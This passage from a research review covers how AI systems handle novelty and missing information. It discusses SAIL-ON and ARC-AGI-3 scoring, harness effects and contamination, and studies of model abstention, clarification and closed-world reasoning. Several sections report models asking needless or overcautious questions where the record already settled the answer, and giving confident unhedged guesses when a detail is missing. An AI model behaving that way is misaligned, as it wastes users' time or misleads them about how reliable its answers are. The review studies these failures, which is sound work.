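| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's |
| Environment | Conditions that do not belong to any particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
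| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Series of changes that no agent causes directly | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

Some of these changes matter much more than others. A slower opponent changes nothing on the board, but a player who pursues only the king may lose under the new winning condition. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and a separate military one. The designers knew the types, although the firewall hid the particular changes from them. An agent's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of change that is not on the list.

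A SAIL-ON trial is a series of instances, such as games of Monopoly. The evaluators run each trial with the agent under test and with a *baseline* agent, a state-of-the-art program with no way to adapt to novelty. Both agents have trained on the ordinary game, and the trial begins with ordinary games. At some point the evaluators change the game without announcing it. The agent under test must report when it detects the change, and the evaluators record how well both agents play throughout. They repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points.

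### Scoring detection and recovery

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection. Suppose the evaluators run 20 trials. In 12, the agent reports a change only after one has happened. In 5, it raises a false alarm before the change, and in 3, it never reports anything.

- The share of *correctly detected trials* is 12 out of 20, or 60%.
- The *false positive* rate is the share of trials with at least one false alarm, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%.
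- The *detection delay* is the number of games between the change and the report, counted only in the 12 correctly detected trials.

The delay can be misleading by itself because it excludes trials in which the agent misses the change. An agent that notices only glaring changes will probably have a short delay.

Two ratios measure how well the agent copes. *Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) compares the agent's score after the change with the baseline's score before it. *Performance task improvement* (PTI) is the agent's share of the two agents' combined score after the change:

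NRP = P<sub>agent, after</sub> / P<sub>baseline, before</sub>

PTI = P<sub>agent, after</sub> / (P<sub>agent, after</sub> + P<sub>baseline, after</sub>)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent under test wins 60% after it. NRP is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the agent wins three quarters as often after the change as the baseline did before it. PTI is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the two won equally often after the change, and 0.67 means that the tested agent won twice as often as the baseline.

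Each ratio can be misleadingly high. If the change makes the game easier, NRP can exceed 1 without any adaptation, although PTI stays at 0.5 if the baseline benefits equally. If the change ruins the baseline, which then wins 1% of its games, an agent that wins 3% has a PTI of 0.75 even though it is nearly useless, as is clear from its NRP of about 0.04. NRP is closer to robustness as a stated bound, because a hospital could require, for example, that performance after a change never fall below 90% of normal.

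The evaluators also calculated both ratios for the first 10% of the games after the change, and PTI for the last 10%. If the agent above wins 35% of the first group and 75% of the last, while the baseline wins 30% of both, the agent's PTI rises from 0.54 to 0.71. An average over all the games would hide the weak start. A weak start matters little in Monopoly, but a driverless car may do the most harm during that early period.

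### What SAIL-ON found

Most surprisingly, an agent's performance after a change in the programme did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents lost little because their methods did not rely on the detail that had changed, much as a thermostat can keep a room warm without detecting an open window. Holder and colleagues conclude that agents can handle novelty through a mix of resilience and adaptation, and that effort spent detecting changes leaves less for coping with them. Several teams also developed ways to characterize the novelty, but this did not significantly improve their agents' ability to adapt.

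The finding concerns how well the agents performed by themselves, in games where they could keep playing. I think detection can still be useful, because a person has no reason to take over if a change goes undetected.

An agent that plays a game can try something and see what happens, so it can learn how the rules have changed. A program that only classifies images gets no such feedback, and needs someone to tell it the correct labels of the new images. The hospital's triage program is mostly in the same position as the image classifier. It could ask a patient another question, but it learns whether its assessment was right only if a doctor reports back.

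The firewall also made it hard for peer reviewers to verify findings that depended on hidden changes, although Holder and colleagues still consider the secrecy essential. They found no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change would be, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. An NRP of 0.75 in Monopoly therefore cannot be compared directly with 0.75 in Minecraft, and neither score predicts how an agent would perform after a change in a hospital.

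NovPhy, one of the benchmarks from this research, changes the physics in a simulated version of Angry Birds. People adapted to the changes better than AI agents did. That comparison dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about AI systems in late 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The agents in SAIL-ON knew the game before it changed, but agents in ARC-AGI-3 face an entirely new game without instructions. The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet founded to measure how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's design.

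Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. It learns from a short prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win. It must act to find out what the keys do and what counts as success, then use what it has learned on later, harder levels. In POMDP terms, both the transition probabilities and the rewards are unknown.

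To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers used no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go", and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that the games differed from one another by comparing the programs needed to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To limit the role of luck, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency for the easy first level.

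Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments refers to this threshold and does not mean that a typical person solves every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

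The scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a fairly efficient person completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for that level is (h/a)², capped slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes the first two at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 20%.

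The foundation stops an agent after about five times the human number of actions. An agent that completed every level just within this limit would therefore score about 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, so slowness alone cannot explain its score. It completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted as they are in the scoring.

Scores then rose quickly. These are record results on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, without software built for the benchmark:

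| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report from the launch, gives a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human standard was then the second-best of the ten players. The foundation later adopted a less demanding standard, the median of those who completed the level. The change in score is tiny compared with the later gains, but it shows that "human level" on a benchmark depends on which humans its designers choose.

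### Why 99.9% is a different result

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports both the 62.7% and a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

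OpenAI had shown in July how much this can matter. The foundation's harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. An agent that must discover hidden rules, like the ForkWorld agents whose controls had been swapped, needs to remember what it has already tried.

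The 99.9% therefore cannot be compared with the 7.8% or the 30.2%, because the earlier models did not have the same memory help. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The same article reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

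The higher score may still be more relevant to a hospital that wants to use Astra. OpenAI says that its products retain earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, so a test without these features measures a system that few customers would use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report them and their cost. He rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

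*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which uses ARC-AGI-3 and a set of practical command-line tasks, treats a changed description, a missing image or an additional action as a different environment, even if the underlying task is the same. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, harness and interface that was tested. If the hospital replaces any of the three after the test, it is using an untested system.

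### Contamination and tuning to the test

A benchmark stops measuring how a system handles new cases once its cases, or very similar ones, enter the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks made of coloured-grid puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and did not mention the benchmark or its colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

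Keeping the test puzzles secret does not fully prevent developers from training for them. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The secret puzzles are then close to the training data. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation therefore released only 25 games, kept 110 private, and made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

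Scores on the public games are weak evidence for the same reason. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more interesting result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves and use it to plan. But the foundation has not verified their score. The researchers also reran any game that scored below 80, using another model or setting, and kept the better result, which raises the average.

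A harness that works well on some games may fail on others. Researchers at Duke University built one with three public games in mind, and the foundation then tried it on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0% with or without it. The model could evidently read the grid and enter moves, so it had lacked a strategy for the first game. People supplied one through the harness, but it did not help with the second game.

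Testing a model on private games cannot show whether its developer trained it on games of the same general kind. Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation attributes Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning. It also reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

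Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. The same question arises for Astra, which came out even later. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is strong evidence that models have become much better at unfamiliar games of this kind, but weaker evidence about how they would handle a new kind of task.

A program can be tuned to a test even if no test data leaks into its training. If the hospital's developers try fifty versions of the triage program and keep the one that does best at the left-out hospital, its score there will probably overstate how well it will do elsewhere, because they used that hospital to choose it. They need another hospital for the final test. Dietterich describes a similar effect in engineering, where designs optimized for cost or weight withstand the hazards on the designers' list but have little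 safety margin, so a small change that is not on the list can cause a failure.

### From a test score to a deployment

The number of different surprises in a test matters more than the number of cases. Ten thousand patients from one new hospital give a precise error rate for that hospital, but they are only one example of a new hospital. Suppose the triage program meets its error limit at 20 new hospitals chosen at random. The 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is then about 14%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Similarly, a system that solved all 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 might still fail on up to about 5% of further games from the same designers.

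These bounds apply only to hospitals or games from the same source as those in the test. SAIL-ON's evaluators invented their changes instead of sampling ones that occur in the world, so its results cannot be used to estimate even within such limits how often an agent will fail in deployment. They can be used to compare how well agents cope with a given change and to find weaknesses that the designers missed.

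ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims that the benchmark's games combine the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that agents face in real tasks. That seems right, but mistakes in the games do no harm, because nothing moves until the agent acts and a wrong move only loses points. A driverless car cannot learn how a Onewheel moves by trial and error, because an error could injure the rider. An agent that learns quickly by experimenting may therefore still be unsafe where it cannot experiment.

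The ARC-AGI-3 games also always have a solution that some person found, and the agent can get all the information it needs by playing. A patient's message may not contain enough information for any verdict. If so, the triage program should ask a question or abstain. Neither earns credit in ARC-AGI-3, so researchers need other tests to measure these abilities, such as questions with a necessary fact removed.

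## Do language models act well when information is missing?

Suppose the patient in the waiting room types "I haven't felt right since yesterday" to a chatbot. The message is an *underspecified request*, a question or instruction that lacks information needed to answer it or carry it out correctly. To handle it well, the chatbot must notice that information is missing, say so instead of guessing, ask a question whose answer would change its advice, and use the reply.

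A chatbot that managed each of these four steps 80% of the time would complete all four only 41% of the time. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models often failed at each step, although the failure rates depended heavily on the model and the task.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Its questions include ones that have missing details, have false premises or can't be answered by anyone. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026), larger models did little better than smaller ones on the benchmark, and training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in subjects the training covered.

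A model may answer a question with missing information because it didn't notice the gap, or it may notice and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by examining the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one of its examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. Nobody can work out how many slices are left without knowing how many the pizza had.

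In this study from May 2026, frontier models answered most complete questions correctly but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones. The lowest figure matches the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, so it says little about the best systems of the time. Gu and colleagues examined that model and one other in detail, using mathematics problems and parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions:

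| What happened on underspecified questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed the gap but answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

Gu and colleagues call the middle row the *detection-to-abstention gap*. Even after noticing that information was missing, both models abstained only about 40% of the time. But most unsupported answers fall in the last row, where the model failed to notice, with about two thirds of the first model's and three fifths of the second's. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because a model could notice missing information without writing about it.

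Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, also from May, measured noticing by asking models directly. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they simply received the question, and a second model checked whether they asked for clarification. These are the results for five of the ten models:

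| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

These models almost never asked for clarification (last column). The third column weakens the claim that they could detect when clarification was needed. GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones, so ambiguity did not prompt its questions.

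Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. A passage about the 1982 film makes "Who played Annie?" easy to answer, but it does not show which film the user meant.

### Coverage and selective risk

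A model can reduce its errors by answering fewer questions, so a fair test needs two measures. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. If the triage program gives verdicts on 80 of 100 patients and 8 of those verdicts are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 10%. It could lower its selective risk by passing every difficult case to a nurse, but its coverage would fall.

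In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) used both measures to isolate the effect of a missing detail. They wrote 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the person or thing being asked about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they gave both forms to five open-weight models (which anyone can download): Google's Gemma 3 27B and its successor Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

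| Average over the five models | Complete question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 38.5% | 34.5% |

The models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined to answer, on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. This caution kept the number of wrong answers from rising, but the number of correct answers fell by almost half.

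The models did not answer the same set of questions in both forms, which could distort the comparison of error rates. Sadi and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 469 cases in which a model answered both forms of a question. The model was right only when given the detail in 97 of these cases and only when the detail was missing in 20, so leaving out the detail did cause errors.

A model that guesses can still warn the user, for example by writing "I think" or "possibly". About three quarters of these models' wrong answers contained no such hedge. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If someone took one right and one wrong answer at random and assumed the more hedged one was wrong, they would be correct 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

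Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest reasoning settings, which may have discouraged both questions and caveats.

### What probes find inside a model

A model's internal activity may contain information that its text does not show. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read this activity. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues applied probes to six open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families just before each model began its answer.

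A probe given one answerable and one unanswerable question, both from the kind of data it was trained on, told them apart about 94% to 98% of the time. Probes also worked on new data when the same sort of information was missing. Those trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems were right 77% to 97% of the time on another set. For questions whose answer was missing from an accompanying text, the range was 77% to 90%.

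Other kinds of unanswerable question gave less consistent results. Probes trained on questions that nobody can settle, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", did little better than chance on one of the mathematics sets. Kamiński and colleagues could not establish whether the models represent such questions separately. A program that only counted words could distinguish these questions from ordinary ones 94% of the time in their data, so the probes may have learned to recognize a style of writing.

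Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations where the user supplied details one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, they indicated too early that the model had enough information, typically by one or two messages. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but no better than a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages.

These results partly support the idea that models "know" when information is missing. For some kinds of gap, the model's internal activity clearly contains information that could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but a successful probe does not show that the model uses this information when it writes its answer.

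### When a missing record means "no"

When a record is complete, the correct response to a question about something missing from it is a firm "no". This inference is known as Reiter's closed-world assumption. Two 2026 benchmarks test whether language models make it at the right times.

Each question in *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states the rule for missing facts. In one question, a company's records show that a piece of software called Service F has passed its unit tests (checks of its individual parts). Software may go into production if it has passed these tests and has deployment approval, but the records do not mention whether Service F has approval. The model is asked whether Service F may go into production.

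| Rule stated in the question | Correct answer | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world: treat anything not stated or derivable as unknown | Unknown | Ask for the missing information |
| Closed-world: treat anything not stated or derivable as false | No | Refuse deployment |
| Local closed-world: treat missing facts as false only for the listed kinds of fact | No if permission to deploy is on the list, otherwise unknown | Refuse or ask, accordingly |

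The benchmark contains 320 scenarios, each posed under all three rules. In 192 of them, the correct answer changes with the rule. A program that treated every missing fact as false would score 70% overall but would not get all three versions right for any of these 192 scenarios. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also count how often a model gets all three versions right.

By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 77.4% and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 78.5%, although their overall accuracy was above 93%. Their errors were mostly overcautious. Both were always right when the local rule left the answer unknown, but when the rule made the answer "no", DeepSeek was right only 62% of the time and Mistral only 57%. When asked to choose an action, both requested more information in over 20% of the cases where the record already justified a refusal. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right 99.3%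 of the time, which suggests that the questions are clear. The smaller Llama 4 Scout did so 18.2% of the time.

Real records rarely come with a stated rule, so a reader has to judge from the source whether a list is complete and what it covers. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) illustrates this with a question about a conference: did any paper in any of its tracks have a title containing "calibrated retrieval"? Suppose a model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a search, the answer is unknown. It is also unknown if the list is a complete index of the main track only, because a matching paper could be in another track.

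Min and colleagues define *over-closure* as answering "no" when the source does not cover the whole question, and *under-closure* as answering "unknown" when it does. They found substantial over-closure across three families of models, mostly when the source's wording only implied that it was partial. Over-closure also occurred with real conference proceedings and drug labels, to varying degrees. Changing the prompt often reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

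In ClosureBench, several models were too reluctant to answer "no" when the question stated the rule, whereas models in Min and colleagues' benchmark answered "no" too readily when they had to infer for themselves whether the information was complete. The tests and models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it does show that making a model more cautious in general would not solve the problem. A triage program that asked again about allergies already marked "asked, none known" would waste time, and one that treated a partial drug label as complete could miss a dangerous interaction.

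### Too many questions and too few

An agent on a long task can spend hours working from a wrong assumption, but each question it asks interrupts somebody. Pu, Lee and colleagues studied this trade-off in *LHAW* (February 2026). They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, programming and the use of software tools, and removed one or two pieces of information from each task. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to check whether the missing information mattered. Finally, they gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, who would supply the missing details if asked.

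These are the results for 100 tool-use tasks. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Tasks passed without a user | Tasks passed with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

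The same models passed between 87% and 100% of the tasks when given complete instructions. Asking therefore reversed about half of the drop in pass rates caused by missing information, and sometimes more.

Asking more questions did not reliably bring larger gains. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in more of its attempts and averaged about 1.7 when it did, compared with about 1.1 for Sonnet. A language model reviewed the attempts that contained questions and found needless ones in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts, 15% to 22% of the Claude models' and 8% to 12% of the Gemini models'. It found that the Gemini models had asked too little in 27% to 31% of their attempts, compared with 21% to 25% for the other models, so the families differed more clearly in asking too much than in asking too little. A common fault in all the models was putting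 several questions into one.

How often a model asked also depended on the task. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in none, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its pass rate from 69% to 91%. Pu and colleagues report that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents than a deleted detail, because it often led them to confidently assume something wrong.

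Models can adjust how often they ask questions when told how disruptive an interruption would be. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 43% more questions than usual when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, and a third fewer when they described a busy executive. Its average progress on the tasks rose by 23.3 points with the normal instructions, 25.6 with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. Asking more questions therefore added only 2.3 points, while asking fewer lost 6.6.

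### Looking before acting

An agent can often find the missing information itself. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed list, but the cart already contains three other products from earlier browsing. The agent can compare the cart with the list instead of asking which products the user wants. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of agents that act before checking.

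One analysis covered 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks: AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. In AppWorld, the agent acted without getting the necessary information in 11 of the 30 failures. In 10 others, it had already seen the information but acted against it. In ALFWorld, these numbers were 8 and 20.

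In one AppWorld task, the user wanted a payment card deleted from all applications. The agent deleted it from one and never checked the others. Jiang and colleagues propose pausing the agent before each action that changes something and checking the action against the available evidence. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of tasks completed in the harder part of AppWorld from 42.0% to 62.6%.

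The samples are small and contain only failures, so they cannot show how often agents act without checking overall. The 20 cases in ALFWorld are still informative because the agent already had what it needed and did not use it, so more searching or asking would not have prevented these failures.

### Using the reply

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) studied the same weakness in conversations. A simulated user revealed complete instructions piece by piece over several messages. Although the models had all the information by the end, their performance was 39% lower on average, across six kinds of task, than when they received the instructions in a single message. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it, even after later messages had shown that it was wrong.

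Asking a question at the right time may not fix this. Kamiński and colleagues built similar conversations and made four small models, with 8 to 12 billion adjustable weights, ask a question whenever a probe indicated that information was missing. Information really was missing in 74% to 88% of these cases, compared with 54% to 58% when the researchers chose the moments at random. But the models did not reliably complete more tasks than they did without the forced questions.

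The researchers then replaced the probe with one that was always right about whether information was missing. This raised the success rate by at most 8 percentage points over the original probe. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in how models use a clarification. The benefit may also have been small because the user in this test would eventually have supplied the remaining details anyway, so asking could only get them sooner.

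The larger models tested in LHAW also had trouble at this step. Among attempts in which the agent asked questions, the reviewing model found signs that the agent had misunderstood the user's reply in 30% of GPT-5.2's, 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

Unlike simulated users, who answer accurately and stay on the subject, real people may not know which details matter. Bean and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,298 members of the British public, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). Participants received descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, while a control group used any source they liked, such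 as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition almost every time, so most of that knowledge was lost in the conversation. Participants often left out symptoms and did not always adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. These figures cannot show how much of the loss came from each cause, or how much it would have helped if the chatbots had asked better questions. The models also date from 2024.

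Lou and Shin describe a similar problem in law. In a survey, American federal judges and court clerks said that common problems in documents from people without lawyers include missing facts and important facts buried in a long story. Legal benchmarks usually give models facts that an expert has selected and put in order. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can help someone who does not know which facts to mention.

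### When a guess is better than a question

One objection to these tests is that they treat asking a question as the right response whenever information is missing, even though a sensible guess can be more useful. For example, few people want a chatbot to ask what they mean by "best" before it recommends a restaurant. In LHAW, agents could reliably infer some of the missing details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the altered programming tasks with no user to ask, more than any other model.

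Whether a model should ask for a missing detail depends on the value of information, as in the tiger problem. The results of Sadi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that value. In the 469 cases where a model answered both forms of a question, having the missing detail corrected 97 answers and spoiled 20, a net gain of 77, or about one in six cases. If models used a reply as well as they used a detail in the original question, asking would prevent about one wrong answer for every six clarifying questions. Asking would then be worthwhile if a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as an interruption. This is almost certainly true for a medicine dose, but may not be for a quiz question.

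A model can also name the actress in each film of *Annie*, or state which film it has assumed. The user can then correct it without having to answer a question first, so the low rate of stated assumptions in *Wrong with Confidence* is harder to defend than the low rate of questions.

Silent defaults can also change without notice. Lou and Shin cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely as complete ones to give worse results after the model or prompt changed. A hospital that relies on its chatbot's unstated assumptions may have to recheck them after every update.

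### Disputed labels and newer models

Researchers do not always agree on which questions are underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for underspecified questions in four standard benchmarks that treat every question as having a definite answer. The model flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions. The question in the paper's title does not specify which championship or year. The benchmark's answer was Manchester City, so it counted GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, as wrong.

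When models rewrote the flagged questions to be more specific, scores rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons. These gains are an upper limit because the rewriting models could see the correct answers. The flags are also uncertain, since the classifier agreed with existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time. Wrongly flagging 16% of clear questions would be enough to produce the lowest share of flagged questions.

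The objection applies most directly to *Knowing but Not Showing*, which uses a collection of ambiguous questions that Huang and colleagues left out of their main dataset. They excluded it because its annotators had applied inconsistent standards and had searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. Some of its "ambiguous" questions may therefore have an obvious intended meaning, and some of its "clear" ones may not be clear. Better labels could change how well GPT-4.1 appears to recognize ambiguity, but not how rarely it asked for clarification.

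Labels are more reliable when researchers remove a necessary fact themselves, as Sadi, Pu and their colleagues did, but they can still misclassify the responses. Sadi and colleagues found that their two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The usual consistency check had not revealed the problem because the raters agreed with each other. The researchers reclassified 247 of 1,420 responses before calculating their results.

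Newer models may do better. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test, while GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at LHAW's tool-use tasks. The difference is large, but LHAW used different tasks and gave its agents a tool for asking, so the comparison does not measure progress between the two models.

The best direct comparison of model generations is in *Wrong with Confidence*, which tested two Gemma models of similar size. Gemma 4 31B asked about incomplete questions no more often than Gemma 3 27B (32.4% against 33.1%). But it was wrong less often when it answered them (50.0% against 60.0%), and a smaller share of its wrong answers were unhedged (60.8% against 80.9%). In ClosureBench, however, Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, did better than the 2026 models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

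None of these tests of whether models ask for missing information included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Both models made large gains on ARC-AGI-3, but those gains are little evidence that they ask when they should, since the benchmark gives no credit for asking questions.

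## Which training methods widen the range of situations a system can handle?

A clarifying question helps only if somebody knows the answer. Nobody can tell a robot exactly how slippery the next metre of path will be, so its developers must prepare it for many possibilities. They can vary the conditions during training, change which errors training penalizes most, start from a model already trained on broader data, or let the system adjust during use. Each method depends on an assumption about how future cases will resemble the training cases.

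### Randomizing the simulator

*Domain randomization* trains a system in a simulator whose settings change from run to run. The settings might include friction, lighting and the mass of objects. The review *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as

max<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>ξ∼p</sub> [ J(π<sub>θ</sub>; ξ) ].

Here ξ is one combination of simulator settings, p is the distribution from which the developer draws them, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy with adjustable weights θ, and J is the policy's expected total reward under those settings. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average of J over settings drawn from p.

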